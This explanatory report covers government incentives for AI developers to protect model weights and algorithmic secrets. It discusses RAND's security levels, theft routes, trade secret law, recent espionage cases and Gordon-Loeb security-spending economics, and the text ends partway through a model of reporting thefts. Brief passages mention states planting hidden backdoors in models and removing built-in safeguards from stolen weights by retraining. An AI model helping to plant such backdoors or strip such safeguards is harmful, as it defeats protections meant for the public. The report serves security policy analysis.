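# Government incentives for AI companies to protect model weights and trade secrets

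## What is being protected and what kinds of incentive exist

Government incentives for AI security are policies that make it cheaper or more rewarding for AI companies to protect their models and research from theft. They range from tax credits and grants to free help from intelligence agencies and security terms in public contracts. They mostly concern frontier developers, whose models are among the most capable of their time. These companies now pay for most of their own security, but a theft would also harm others, which is the usual argument for public funding.

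### Weights and algorithmic secrets

A trained AI model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which training adjusts until the model performs well. According to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a study by the research organisation RAND (2024), a thief who copied the file would need only computing power and a description of the model's architecture (the layout of the network before training) to run it, and might be able to infer the architecture from the weights. The thief would avoid the cost of training. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now old models. Built-in safeguards offer limited protection because many of them are in the weights themselves, as the research agenda *AI Security Priorities* (2026) notes, and someone who holds the weights can try to remove them through further training.

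Algorithmic secrets are the unpublished methods, code and know-how used to train and run a model. A thief can take them without accessing the weights. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a second RAND study, gives examples such as a more efficient network design, a better way of cleaning training data, or a technique that makes a finished model cheaper to run. Their value can be measured in computing power saved. For language models between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power needed to reach a fixed level of performance roughly every eight months.

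A thief can use stolen weights immediately, but they are only one model, and a better one usually follows. A stolen method gives the thief nothing to run at first, but it can improve every model the thief trains afterwards. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains models on people's ratings of their answers. A rival that had obtained it before publication would have gained no new model, but could have made each of its own models much more usable. A stolen method helps only a thief who has chips, data and engineers, or who can sell it to somebody who does. Some methods lose their value within weeks because other laboratories find them independently, while others stay valuable for years.

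### Who might take them, and how

Possible thieves range from hobbyists to criminal gangs, disgruntled employees and the intelligence services of large states. RAND's 2024 study lists 38 ways of getting at weights, in nine categories, and reports that attackers have used the vast majority of them against real targets of some kind. The routes differ widely in how much they cost to close, which matters more for policy than the details of each one.

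Hacking from outside is the familiar form of theft, and much of it is cheap to stop. Prompt software updates and two-factor authentication defeat a good deal of ordinary crime. The remaining attacks are expensive to stop because they use "zero-days", flaws that the software's maker does not yet know about. A state can stockpile zero-days and reuse them, so each additional attack costs it little. The defender cannot patch an unknown flaw and has to reduce the number of places where one could do damage, which usually means removing tools and connections that staff find convenient.

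Insiders are harder to guard against. An employee may steal on their own initiative or under bribery or extortion, and a rival may plant someone by having them apply for a job. RAND's interviewees broadly agreed that insiders were a serious risk but disagreed about the remedy. Some held that weights cannot be secure unless the number of people with access falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. Much of the burden of guarding against insiders is slower research, which doesn't appear in the security budget, so a subsidy that pays a share of invoices will have trouble compensating for it.

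A company also depends on suppliers of cloud services, software, chips and office equipment, and an attacker can get in through any of them. The company can vet its suppliers only to a limited extent. To meet the highest level on RAND's scale, it would have to build critical software and hardware itself or buy them only from extremely reliable sources, which few companies can do alone.

Distillation copies some of a model's abilities without taking its weights, by training a new model on the existing model's outputs. The attacker may look like any other paying customer. Defences include limits on how many queries each account can make and filters for suspicious patterns of use, but these risk turning away honest customers. RAND's experts were unsure how well such attacks, or the defences against them, work.

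Money spent blocking one route of attack does not make up for a gap in another. RAND gives the example of a well-defended system with a forgotten, less secure copy of the weights elsewhere on the network. The firm or the taxpayer can therefore spend a great deal on security that adds little protection.

Algorithmic secrets bring further difficulties. The weights of a frontier model run to terabytes, so a company can keep them in a few places and watch for large transfers, but a method may fit into a few sentences. It also exists in code on laptops, design documents, chat messages and the memories of the people who worked on it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues count 44 routes for stealing such secrets, and their expert participants rated those involving people as highly feasible even for weak attackers. The researchers' main remedy is compartmentalisation, where each person sees only the part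 they need. At higher levels of security, it also restricts travel, remote work and ordinary conversation between colleagues.

### Trade secrets in US law

US law can protect both kinds of asset as trade secrets. The federal definition covers nearly any business, scientific or technical information, in any form, that meets two conditions. Villasenor (2025) describes them in *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race*, testimony to a subcommittee of the US House of Representatives. The owner must have taken "reasonable measures to keep such information secret", and the information must have economic value because other people who could profit from it do not generally know it and cannot readily find it out by proper means. Villasenor says that algorithms, source code, design documents and the way a firm selects its training data can all qualify. Model weights also fit the definition if they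 are secret, which excludes weights that a company has published.

Two federal statutes protect information that meets the definition. The Economic Espionage Act of 1996 makes the theft of trade secrets a crime, with separate offences for theft that benefits a foreign government and for theft that benefits anyone else commercially. The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 lets the owner sue in federal court.

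The first condition is a small incentive, since a firm that takes no precautions loses its legal protection. But the definition does not specify a level of security, and measures that satisfy a court may fall far short of what would stop a foreign intelligence service. The law also deliberately leaves open one major way for know-how to reach competitors. An engineer may not take an employer's algorithms to a competitor, but may use general skill and experience to design new ones there. Villasenor regards that freedom as part of the US industry's strength.

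### RAND's five security levels

The phrase "reasonable measures" is too vague to serve as a condition for financial incentives. Most discussions instead use the scale from RAND's 2024 study, which ranks the protection of weights by the kind of attacker it would probably defeat.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Examples of what it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Second login factor, regular updates, commercial security products |
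| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and insiders | Access to weights only through restricted software, two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
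| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights on a fully isolated network, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it, and costs rise steeply from one level to the next. Experts largely agreed on the contents of SL1 and SL2 but disagreed about what the strongest attackers would require. Some said SL3 measures would already be enough against anyone, while others said no system could seriously hinder the best state attackers. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from the national security community. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues have since added a parallel five-step scale for algorithmic secrets that builds on the one for weights.

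Developers' current level of security is hard to establish because they publish commitments more readily than results. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, a 2025 essay by Nevo, first author of RAND's study of weights, examined two such commitments. Google DeepMind planned to reach SL2, a level that does not cover insiders or criminal syndicates, for models that would substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI did not commit to any concrete security measures for models that would make biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Either company may do more than it promised, or may have revised its commitments since the essay was published. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated safety frameworks in 2025.

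There is less evidence about what developers actually do. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write only that most frontier developers "might" already have the measures at the lower levels. In the undated talk *Security*, Thiergart said that some weights were still on researchers' own machines and laptops, which SL2 rules out. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, the SL5 Task Force's undated description of a project that Thiergart co-leads, puts current best practice below SL5. The project aims to make it possible for US laboratories to put SL5 in place within three to six months of deciding to.

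### The record of thefts so far

Bengio and colleagues knew of no publicly confirmed theft of weights as of December 2025. RAND had earlier counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its day leaked irreversibly. The models came from Meta and the French company Mistral. Neither count is good evidence of how often states steal weights, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of the well-resourced state attacks they knew about had never become public.

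Two criminal cases from 2026 are also relevant, though neither involves a confirmed theft of weights. The more detailed one concerns Linwei Ding, a software engineer who joined Google in 2019. *US Sanctions Five Chinese Entities Involved in Theft of Google Trade Secrets* (China Money Network, 2026) reports trial evidence that Ding uploaded more than two thousand pages of confidential material to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and April 2023. The material described the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train large models. While still at Google, Ding also negotiated to become chief technology officer of a Chinese start-up and then founded another company.

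A jury convicted Ding in January 2026 on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of trade secret theft. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because the evidence did not show that Ding knew or intended that the Chinese government would benefit (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer's conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). The trade secret counts stood, each with a maximum of ten years. Chhabria sentenced Ding to one year less a day in prison and ordered him to pay nearly $190,000 in restitution and a $2,500 fine (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026). In October the State Department sanctioned five Chinese entities, including Ding's company. Ding is appealing (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*). One prison sentence is weak evidence about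 deterrence in general, but it gives companies little reason to rely on the courts instead of their own security. Ding also took the documents despite precautions that the jury presumably found reasonable.

The second case is an allegation against an OpenAI engineer, whom the US Department of Justice charged with using, or trying to use, a device to intercept speech, as it announced in October 2026 in *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Officials say the engineer hid a recorder in a conference room to capture sensitive talk about the company's technology, according to ABC News, in *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). The engineer has pleaded not guilty, the Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November. OpenAI saw no sign that anyone had reached its weights, according to TechSpot's October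 report, "OpenAI employee arrested". If the allegation is true, the engineer was after secrets that people reveal by talking, the kind that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues worry about most.

### The kinds of incentive

Governments have several ways to change what a firm spends on closing these routes. Suppose a firm spends $100 million a year on qualifying security.

- A deduction reduces the profit on which the firm pays tax. At a tax rate of 21 per cent, deducting the $100 million saves $21 million. Firms can generally deduct security costs already, so a special deduction has to allow more than the full cost or allow it sooner.
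- A tax credit comes off the tax bill itself. A 20 per cent credit is worth $20 million, on top of any deduction that the rules still permit.
- A refundable credit pays out in cash when the firm owes too little tax to use it, which matters to a developer still making losses. With a non-refundable one, that developer gets nothing until it owes tax, and then only if the rules let it carry the credit forward.
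- A volume credit applies to all $100 million. An incremental credit applies only above a baseline, so with a baseline of $80 million the same 20 per cent yields $4 million.
- A grant pays for a particular project. Nevo wants US science and defence agencies to fund research on secure AI hardware, for example.
- A free government service gives help in kind. Nevo proposes quarterly mock attacks on important AI systems, led by the National Security Agency, US Cyber Command and the CIA, with tools that commercial testers do not have.
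- A contract condition makes a stated level of security the price of selling to the government.
- A safe harbour shields a firm from some legal liability if it meets a stated standard.
- A condition attached to other support makes security a term of something else that the firm wants, such as public land, electricity or a loan guarantee.

A tax credit specifically for protecting AI weights appears to exist only as a proposal, such as the one from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation. The evidence doesn't support a firmer claim, because a country's general tax credit for research or cybersecurity could cover some of the same spending without mentioning AI.

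## How much a firm spends on security when left alone

To judge any of these incentives, a policymaker first needs to know what a firm would spend on security without it. There is little direct evidence on AI developers, so the usual starting point is a general economic model of security spending. In *The Economics of Information Security Investment*, Gordon and Loeb (2002) modeled how much a profit-seeking firm should spend to protect a given set of information. Their examples were customer lists, accounts and strategic plans. Farrow (2016), in *Defining Losses in the Gordon and Loeb Model*, interprets the model broadly enough to cover algorithms and intellectual property, and it applies equally well to model weights.

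### The firm's calculation

Gordon and Loeb start with the money the firm would lose in a breach, the chance of an attack, and the chance v that an attack succeeds against the protection already in place. They assume that the firm cannot change the chance of an attack, so they multiply that chance by the loss and call the result L. If the firm spends nothing more on security, its expected loss is v × L.

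The firm can then spend an additional amount z, which lowers the breach probability from v to S(z, v). Each extra dollar lowers it by less than the dollar before. By spending enough, the firm can bring the probability as close to zero as it likes, but never to zero.

The firm wants the smallest possible total of what it spends and what it still expects to lose:

z + S(z, v) × L

As long as one more dollar of security cuts the expected loss by more than a dollar, the firm gains by spending it. It stops when the last dollar saves exactly one dollar. If S′ is the change in the breach probability per extra dollar, the stopping point is where

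−S′(z, v) × L = 1

A firm that follows this rule knowingly accepts some risk of theft. If even the first dollar spent on security would save less than a dollar, the firm spends nothing.

An invented example makes this concrete. Suppose that a theft of weights would cost a frontier developer $10 billion, that an attack is certain to come, and that the existing defences give it a 30 per cent chance of success. The expected loss is $3 billion. Suppose also that extra spending lowers the risk according to one of the formulas that Gordon and Loeb analysed:

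S = v / (az + 1)

Here z is in millions of dollars, and a, which measures how productive the spending is, equals 0.01. The first $100 million cuts the risk from 30 to 15 per cent, and the next $100 million cuts it only to 10 per cent. The algebra below is also in millions of dollars.

- The total to minimise is z + vL / (az + 1).
- Setting its derivative to zero gives avL / (az + 1)² = 1.
- So az + 1 = √(avL) = √(0.01 × 0.3 × 10,000) = √30 ≈ 5.48.
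- So z = (5.48 − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 448.
- The remaining risk is S = 0.3 / 5.48 ≈ 0.055.

The firm spends about $448 million on security and accepts a 5.5 per cent risk of theft. It doesn't cut the risk to 3 per cent because that would cost another $452 million and reduce its expected loss by only $248 million.

Recent papers on AI use formulas of the same shape. *The Security Cost of Intelligence* (2026) models firms that deploy AI, with the same square root in the breach probability and a similar threshold below which a firm buys no extra protection. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, uses a mathematically identical family of curves for spending on safer model behaviour, because error rates in machine learning tend to fall this way as training data grows. The real formula for the risk of theft is unknown. This one is convenient, but neither paper is evidence that the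 risk follows it.

### The 37 per cent ceiling

The firm in the example spends the equivalent of 15 per cent of its $3 billion expected loss on security. Gordon and Loeb's best-known result is that this share cannot exceed 1/e, or about 37 per cent, for two families of breach function, where e is the base of natural logarithms. The first family is v / (az + 1)ᵝ, where β is at least 1, and the second is v raised to the power az + 1. For the first family with β = 1, as in the example, the ceiling is 25 per cent.

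The percentage applies to the expected loss, not the full cost of a breach, so the general ceiling for the invented firm is about $1.1 billion rather than $3.7 billion. The best budget is often well below that.

Gordon and Loeb left open whether the ceiling holds for every breach function that meets their assumptions. In *Coordination in Network Security Games*, Lelarge (2012) proved that it holds for log-convex functions, a much wider group than Gordon and Loeb had covered. With these functions, each extra dollar removes no larger a percentage of the remaining risk than the dollar before.

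1. Let R be the expected loss that remains once the firm has spent its chosen amount z. The last dollar saved one dollar, so it removed a fraction 1/R of the remaining risk.
2. Under Lelarge's condition, every earlier dollar removed at least that fraction. Working backwards, the original expected loss must have been at least R × e^(z/R).
3. Spending as a share of the original expected loss is therefore at most (z/R) × e^(−z/R).
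4. That expression is largest when z equals R, and there it equals 1/e.

Lelarge's condition suits defences built in independent layers. If a thief has to get through every layer, the chance of success is the product of the chances of passing each one, and a sensible firm first buys the layers that remove the most risk per dollar. RAND's higher security levels call for independent layers. But where a single gap remains, such as the forgotten copy of the weights that RAND describes, the dollar that closes it may remove more risk than all the dollars before it, so the ceiling may not hold. The ceiling can also fail when protection comes in large steps.

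Willemson, in *On the Gordon&Loeb Model for Information Security Investment*, found counterexamples by considering threats that a finite sum could remove altogether. Suppose that sum is b and that, until the firm has spent it, the breach probability is

S = v × (1 − z/b)ᵏ

As k falls towards 2, the optimal share of the expected loss can rise towards 50 per cent. With k close to 2, a firm with an expected loss of $3 billion that could buy complete safety for the same amount would spend about $1.5 billion. Willemson then showed how to smooth the curve so that it meets all of Gordon and Loeb's original assumptions, including that the risk never reaches zero. Relaxing the requirement that the curve's second derivative be continuous lets the share come arbitrarily close to 100 per cent.

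*Investing in Cybersecurity*, a later account of the model, accepts that the 37 per cent rule can fail outside Lelarge's conditions, but this qualification is often omitted. For example, *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that organisations using AI agents spend no more than about a third of the expected harm on controls, and treats anything above that as over-insurance. Exceeding this ceiling does not show that a frontier developer spends too much on security unless there is evidence that its defences meet those conditions.

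### Adding the losses of other people

The calculation so far includes only the firm's own losses. Gordon and Loeb noted in 2002 that they had left out harm to others, and they added it in a 2015 paper with William Lucyshyn and Lei Zhou. That version, summarised in *Investing in Cybersecurity*, splits the loss into a private part, P, and an external part, X, which falls on other organisations and individuals.

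The firm still stops where −S′ × P = 1, because it doesn't bear X. Society as a whole would want it to continue until

−S′ × (P + X) = 1

At the point where the firm stops, one more dollar of security would save the firm one dollar and save everyone, including the firm, a total of (P + X) / P dollars. Each further dollar removes less risk, so the total saving from an extra dollar falls to one dollar only at a higher level of spending. The firm is still acting in its own interest, and the US Council of Economic Advisers' *The Cost of Malicious Cyber Activity to the U.S. Economy* (2018) calls the result "rational underinvestment".

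Suppose that the theft in the example would cost other people $30 billion on top of the firm's $10 billion. The total loss is then $40 billion, and the same algebra gives:

- az + 1 = √(0.01 × 0.3 × 40,000) = √120 ≈ 10.95.
- z = (10.95 − 1) / 0.01 ≈ 995.
- S = 0.3 / 10.95 ≈ 0.027.

The best spending for society is about $995 million, which leaves a risk of 2.7 per cent. The gap between the private and the social optimum is about $548 million. With this breach function, the gap for any firm that spends something is

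√(vP/a) × (√k − 1)

where k is the total loss divided by the private loss. In the example k is 4, so the square root of k is 2 and the best risk for society is half the risk the firm would choose. A loss four times as large justifies only a little more than twice the spending, because the cheap reductions in risk come first.

The extra $548 million would lower the firm's own expected loss by $274 million, leaving the firm $274 million worse off. Other people's expected losses would fall by $822 million. Society would gain $548 million on balance, but the firm has no reason to spend the money at a loss to itself. A tax credit is meant to narrow the gap by reducing what the firm pays for each dollar of security.

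The 37 per cent ceiling also applies to the combined loss, under the same conditions. In the example, it would allow spending of up to $4.4 billion, over four times the social optimum, so it is very little help in deciding how large a subsidy should be.

### How sensitive the answer is

The productivity of security spending, a, is probably the least certain number in the example, so the table varies it and keeps everything else fixed. Dividing $1 million by a gives the cost of halving the initial risk, which is easier to picture than a itself.

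| Value of a | Cost of halving the initial risk | Firm spends | Risk left | Best for society | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | $10 million | $163 million | 1.7% | $336 million | 0.9% |
| 0.01 | $100 million | $448 million | 5.5% | $995 million | 2.7% |
| 0.001 | $1 billion | $732 million | 17.3% | $2,464 million | 8.7% |
| 0.0003 | $3.3 billion | nothing | 30% | $2,991 million | 15.8% |

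When security is ten times less productive than in the original example, the firm spends more and still ends up with over three times the risk. In the last row it spends nothing, because its first dollar would save it only 90 cents, although society would still want it to spend about $3 billion. A small security budget can therefore mean either that protection is cheap and works well or that the firm has decided it isn't worth paying for, and the budget alone doesn't show which.

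Nobody yet knows which row of the table applies to a frontier developer facing a foreign intelligence service. RAND's experts disagree so much about such attackers that their views could easily span most of the rows.

Gordon and Loeb found that a firm may also give up on protecting information that is very vulnerable. In an example using the second of their two families, with a potential loss of $400,000, the firm spent nothing when its vulnerability, v, was below roughly 10 per cent or above roughly 70 per cent. Very safe information doesn't need the spending, and spending on very exposed information has little effect. Their example of very exposed information is a company's plan to sell one of its divisions, which can leak through so many people that monitoring them all costs too much. Algorithmic secrets leak in much the same way, so a firm could sensibly protect its weights and leave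 much of its know-how exposed, even if other people would lose heavily from the theft of either.

### What the model leaves out

Gordon and Loeb acknowledged that the attackers in their model do not react to the defender. An intelligence service would react to a closed route by trying another or committing more people, and a thief may also turn to a less protected rival. In *Economics and Optimal Investment Policies of Attackers and Defenders in Cybersecurity* (2022), the attacker also chooses how much to spend, and the results are quite different. The defender may do best to spend up to the whole potential loss, and a modest change in vulnerability can shift the best response from spending nothing to an all-out defence. Gordon and Loeb's recommended spending was too low over broad ranges of vulnerability.

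Attackers' reactions to security spending can also help the defender. *Analyzing Investment Incentives under METI's New Rating System* (Kanai and Matsuura, 2026) builds on a version of the model in which spending lowers both the chance of an attack and its chance of success, since a thief may avoid a target that looks difficult. This seems more plausible for criminals, who can choose among many victims, than for a state that wants one particular AI model.

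The calculation also works only if someone can estimate the losses. Gordon and Loeb assumed that a firm cares only about its average loss, so it would treat a one-in-ten chance of losing $10 billion the same as a certain loss of $1 billion. They thought this unrealistic for catastrophes and wrote that the model was "not intended to cover protection of national/public assets". Stolen weights might cause harm on a national scale, so this exclusion may apply to them. A firm that dislikes risk would spend more than the model implies, by an amount that depends on how strong that dislike is.

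More than twenty years later, the inputs are still hard to obtain. According to the Robert H. Smith School of Business' *Smith Researchers Produce New Framework for Smarter Cybersecurity Budgeting* (2026), a 2026 paper by Gordon, Loeb and Zhou lists the probability of a breach, the size of catastrophic losses and the productivity of spending among the persistent problems in security budgeting. They advise firms to keep updating their estimates. This is reasonable for frequent attacks but harder to do for an event that may happen only once.

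At least with this breach function, an error in the estimated loss leads to a proportionally smaller error in the budget. If the total loss in the example were $400 billion instead of $40 billion, the best spending for society would rise from $995 million to about $3.4 billion, a little over three times as much. That range is still too wide for setting a subsidy with any precision.

Gordon and Loeb's model also leaves out the way security can slow research by restricting access. They recognised the conflict between secrecy and access, and illustrated it with a computer buried in concrete thirty feet underground, which is perfectly safe but useless. The slowdown could be large for AI developers. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) warns that overly strict security requirements could limit innovation, and it counts competitive pressure among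 the reasons to doubt that self-regulation is enough.

The invented example can take in such a cost. Suppose that every dollar of security also causes a dollar's worth of delay in research. The firm now stops when its last dollar of spending saves two dollars of expected loss:

- avL / (az + 1)² = 2, so az + 1 = √15 ≈ 3.87.
- z ≈ 287, and S ≈ 0.077.

The firm's security budget falls from $448 million to $287 million, and the risk of theft rises from 5.5 to 7.7 per cent. The firm is paying twice for each measure, so the smaller budget does not show that it is careless.

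### Tests against data

*Empirical-Analysis Methodology for Information-Security Investment* (Liu, Tanaka and Matsuura, 2008) tested parts of the model on ordinary companies, using a survey of Japanese firms to examine how vulnerability to computer viruses relates to the effect of security investment. It found only weak support for the model, but clearer evidence that firms combining technical defences with a security policy and staff training had markedly fewer virus incidents, especially if they had all three in both 2002 and 2003.

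*An Empirical Analysis of the Effectiveness of Information Security Measures* (Iidaka, Hanamura and colleagues, 2013) also studied viruses in Japanese firms. Filtering web content and restricting the movement of storage devices and computers in and out of the workplace both significantly lowered the probability of infection. This fits the model's premise that protection reduces risk, but it does not establish how risk falls as spending rises, which determines how much a firm should spend.

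Gordon and Loeb's own business school, the Robert H. Smith School of Business (2007), was more positive, writing that tests in several settings had at least partially confirmed the model. Gandal, however, wrote that little if anything was known about how vulnerabilities, attempted attacks, precautions and breaches relate to one another within firms. In data on just under 1,000 small and medium-sized British firms, Gandal found meaningful correlations between breaches and the other variables.

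Correlations like these are hard to turn into a value for a. Large, successful firms attract more attacks and also buy more security, so heavy spenders can suffer more breaches even when the spending works. Many victims never notice a breach or never report it. Both problems are probably worse for theft of model weights, because there are few targets and the most capable thieves try hardest to stay hidden.

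## Whether AI developers really spend too little

In Gordon and Loeb's model, a firm underspends on security when other people bear part of the loss from a breach. Whether this applies to frontier developers depends on how large that external loss is and how much of a developer's own loss becomes someone else's gain. Nobody has measured either well, so most of the argument relies on reasoning about incentives, with some evidence from other industries.

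### The case for a shortfall

Nevo gives two reasons why the market will not produce enough security. The first is that companies bear only a fraction of the harm. For example, a foreign power might plant a hidden backdoor in a model and save it for a war, and the company's profits would not suffer in peacetime. The same reasoning applies if a state steals the weights and uses them secretly.

*Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece in The Cipher Brief, describes how China could use a stolen model for military purposes, to find zero-days or to attack American infrastructure. China could also distil the model into smaller, cheaper ones, which would weaken US controls on chip exports. Few of these harms would reduce the developer's revenue.

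Anthropic described both kinds of loss in a filing from October 2026, before its initial public offering. *The China Clause* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reports that the company warned that copying its models could let competitors launch cheaper products, and that the copies might lack its safety controls. Cheaper competing products would hurt Anthropic, while missing safety controls would mostly hurt other people. Anthropic also called model weights high-value targets for state-sponsored theft. But companies write risk disclosures to cover whatever might go wrong, so the warning is weak evidence of how likely or damaging a theft would be.

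Nevo's second reason is competition. A company that invests heavily in security falls behind rivals that do not. In the invented example from the previous section, adding a dollar of research delay for every dollar spent on security cut the firm's security budget from $448 million to $287 million. Suppose the only cost of delay is losing customers to faster rivals. If all the leading firms slowed down together, none would lose its place, so society has no reason to count that cost. The firm then spends $161 million too little on security, even if a theft would hurt nobody else. To the extent that delay also holds back useful products, society does bear a cost, and the shortfall is smaller.

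Anthropic shows some sign of this pressure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as saying that the company will not slow frontier development unless the rest of the industry does too. This is about the pace of AI development in general, but a security measure that slows research would presumably meet the same resistance.

Nevo also points to the gap between SL5 and what Google DeepMind and OpenAI had publicly committed to by 2025. This gap does not by itself show that developers spend too little, because RAND defined SL5 by the attackers it should stop, without asking whether the protection is worth its cost. Nevo writes that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier AI systems and defend them against top-priority operations by the most capable states, so a developer could not simply have bought SL5. Nevo proposes building the tools now so that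 the United States can raise security quickly if a model becomes strategically important, rather than having every developer adopt SL5 immediately.

Google DeepMind's plan to stop at SL2 is more telling, because most of what SL3 requires seems to be available already.

### What developers spend

Budgets would be better evidence than commitments, but few figures for frontier developers are public. *Snatched secrets* (Basuchoudhary and Searle, 2019) cites older figures from other industries. One study suggested that financial firms spent 1 to 2 per cent of their IT budgets on security, and a 2016 industry estimate put the average firm's spending on security and risk management at 5.6 per cent.

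These percentages do not transfer well to AI. Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's commitments for computing power at roughly $800 billion. One per cent of that is $8 billion and 5.6 per cent is about $45 billion, and neither is a sensible guess at what the company should spend on security. Most of the money pays for chips and data centres, and the cost of guarding a company's weights does not rise in proportion to the number of chips it has.

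The filing is more useful for judging whether a leading developer could afford to spend more. Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic had $131 billion on hand and took in $16.8 billion of revenue in the third quarter of 2026. In the invented example, the best level of spending for society was $995 million, less than 1 per cent of that cash. If a company this rich underspends, it is probably because the extra security isn't worth the money or the delay to the company itself, rather than because it has run out of money. A smaller developer may be short of cash.

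Breaches can't replace budget data as evidence that AI developers spend too little on security. The Cipher Brief mentions a 2023 intrusion into OpenAI's internal messaging system that exposed details of the design of its AI systems, but even a firm that spends the right amount accepts some risk and will sometimes be breached.

Companies also have reasons to stay vague. Basuchoudhary and Searle cite a finding that firms that mention their trade secrets in financial filings are more likely to suffer a breach afterwards. The filings may attract thieves, or firms with valuable secrets may both mention them more and be attacked more. A rule that made developers publish detailed security budgets could have drawbacks too.

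### What developers already stand to lose

The first argument against a shortfall in security spending is that a developer has a great deal to lose. If a competitor stole a frontier model and sold access to it cheaply, the developer would bear much of the damage. The Cipher Brief predicts that Chinese companies will do something similar with distilled copies of stolen models.

In the invented example, the firm stood to lose $10 billion and other people $30 billion, and the firm spent $548 million too little. If the firm stood to lose $90 billion instead, and other people still $30 billion, it would spend about $1,543 million. The best amount for society would be about $1,797 million. The shortfall would be only $254 million, because the firm, in protecting itself, would already pay for most of the protection other people need.

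How much a developer loses from a theft depends on what the thief does with the model. An intelligence service that used stolen weights for hacking would not take any of the developer's customers, and the developer might never find out. The developer would lose little, even though the harm to others would be large. A developer that sets its security budget out of fear of cheap competitors also gets some protection against spies, but many of the measures that stop an ordinary competitor do not stop a state.

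Investors don't reliably punish weak security either. In the research that Basuchoudhary and Searle review, news of a breach often lowers a company's share price, but the effect tends to be small or short-lived, and two decades of findings are mixed. One study found that share prices fell after companies announced thefts of trade secrets. None of this research covers frontier AI developers, whose value depends much more on a few secrets.

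A developer may also care about other people's losses. Anthropic's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) states that the company is a public benefit corporation, which must balance its shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of those its conduct materially affects. A company that gave full weight to outsiders' losses would have no shortfall of the first kind that Nevo describes. But the duty does not specify how much weight each interest must get, and Mowshowitz thinks the company played down its willingness to pay real costs for safety.

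### When secrecy spending is too high

Economists who study trade secret law have often worried that firms will spend too much on protecting their secrets, rather than too little. *Some Economics of Trade Secret Law* (Friedman, Landes and Posner, 1991) argues that the law exists partly to spare firms wasteful precautions. Without it, companies would spend more on walls and guards, and rivals would spend more on getting past them. When the law prohibits a form of spying that is cheap to carry out and expensive to block, both sides can save that money.

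The usual illustration is a 1970 case in which two photographers in an aeroplane took pictures of a chemical plant that DuPont was building in Texas. The pictures could have revealed a secret process. The appeals court ruled that this was an improper way to obtain a secret, because DuPont should not have to put an expensive roof over a building site.

Lemley (2008), in *The Surprising Virtues of Treating Trade Secrets as IP Rights*, adds that firms share too little when they rely on secrecy alone. A company that can sue if someone betrays its confidence can share what it knows with more employees, suppliers and business partners. This applies quite directly to AI laboratories that compartmentalise their research.

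A second reason private spending can be too high is that when a competitor steals a method, part of the owner's loss is the competitor's gain, and customers may gain from lower prices. *Securitizing Innovation to Protect Trade Secrets Between "the East" and "the West"* (Vecellio Segate, 2020) makes this point about theft within one country, which changes who can exploit a secret but does little harm to the national economy. Theft across borders can damage both a state's economy and its security.

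Gordon and Loeb's model can take in these gains. Let P be the firm's loss, X the external loss, and T the part of the firm's loss that other people gain. Society's net loss is

P + X − T

The firm still considers only P, so it spends too little if X is larger than T and too much if X is smaller. Suppose a domestic rival steals a secret. The owner loses $10 billion, the rival and its customers gain $8 billion of that, and nobody else is harmed, so the net loss is $2 billion. With the same breach function as before, the best spending for society is about $145 million, but the firm spends $448 million, about three times as much.

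A government therefore has to decide whose gains count. It would probably count lower prices for its own citizens but not a foreign army's new abilities. On that basis, T is small and X may be very large when a hostile state commits the theft, which favours Nevo's view. When a method leaks from one American laboratory to another, T may well be larger than X, and a subsidy for tighter secrecy could make things worse.

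Legal protection also replaces security spending only where the law can reach the thief. A court can stop a domestic competitor from using a stolen method, but it can do very little to a foreign intelligence service. Even when the owner wins, compensation has limits because, as Vecellio Segate stresses, no court can make public information secret again. Vecellio Segate concludes that governments should set compulsory security standards and fine companies that fall below them. The fact that theft cannot be undone is a good reason to value prevention over lawsuits, but it does not show that companies spend too little on prevention, because a company that could lose a secret permanently has a strong reason to consider that risk when deciding how much to spend.

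Trade secret law is supposed to spare companies some precautions, but its "reasonable measures" test requires others and so pushes firms to spend more. Lemley doubted that the test made sense as a separate requirement, for roughly this reason.

*Snatched Secrets* (Basu Choudhary and Searle, 2017, conference draft) suggests that courts could use the test to raise security by asking more of companies before granting protection. It also acknowledges that courts may set the standard too low, because they decide one dispute at a time and need not consider how one firm's security benefits everyone else. The test probably changes little for frontier developers at present, since Google's precautions were good enough for a conviction in the Ding case.

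### Reporting a theft to the government

A firm's security also affects what the government will do after a theft. Basuchoudhary and Searle model this as a game between a company that has lost a trade secret and an agency such as the FBI.

1. The company has either high or low security. It knows which, but the agency knows only the share of companies with high security, α.
2. A theft occurs, and the company decides whether to report it.
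3. If the company reports the theft, the agency gives the case high or low priority.

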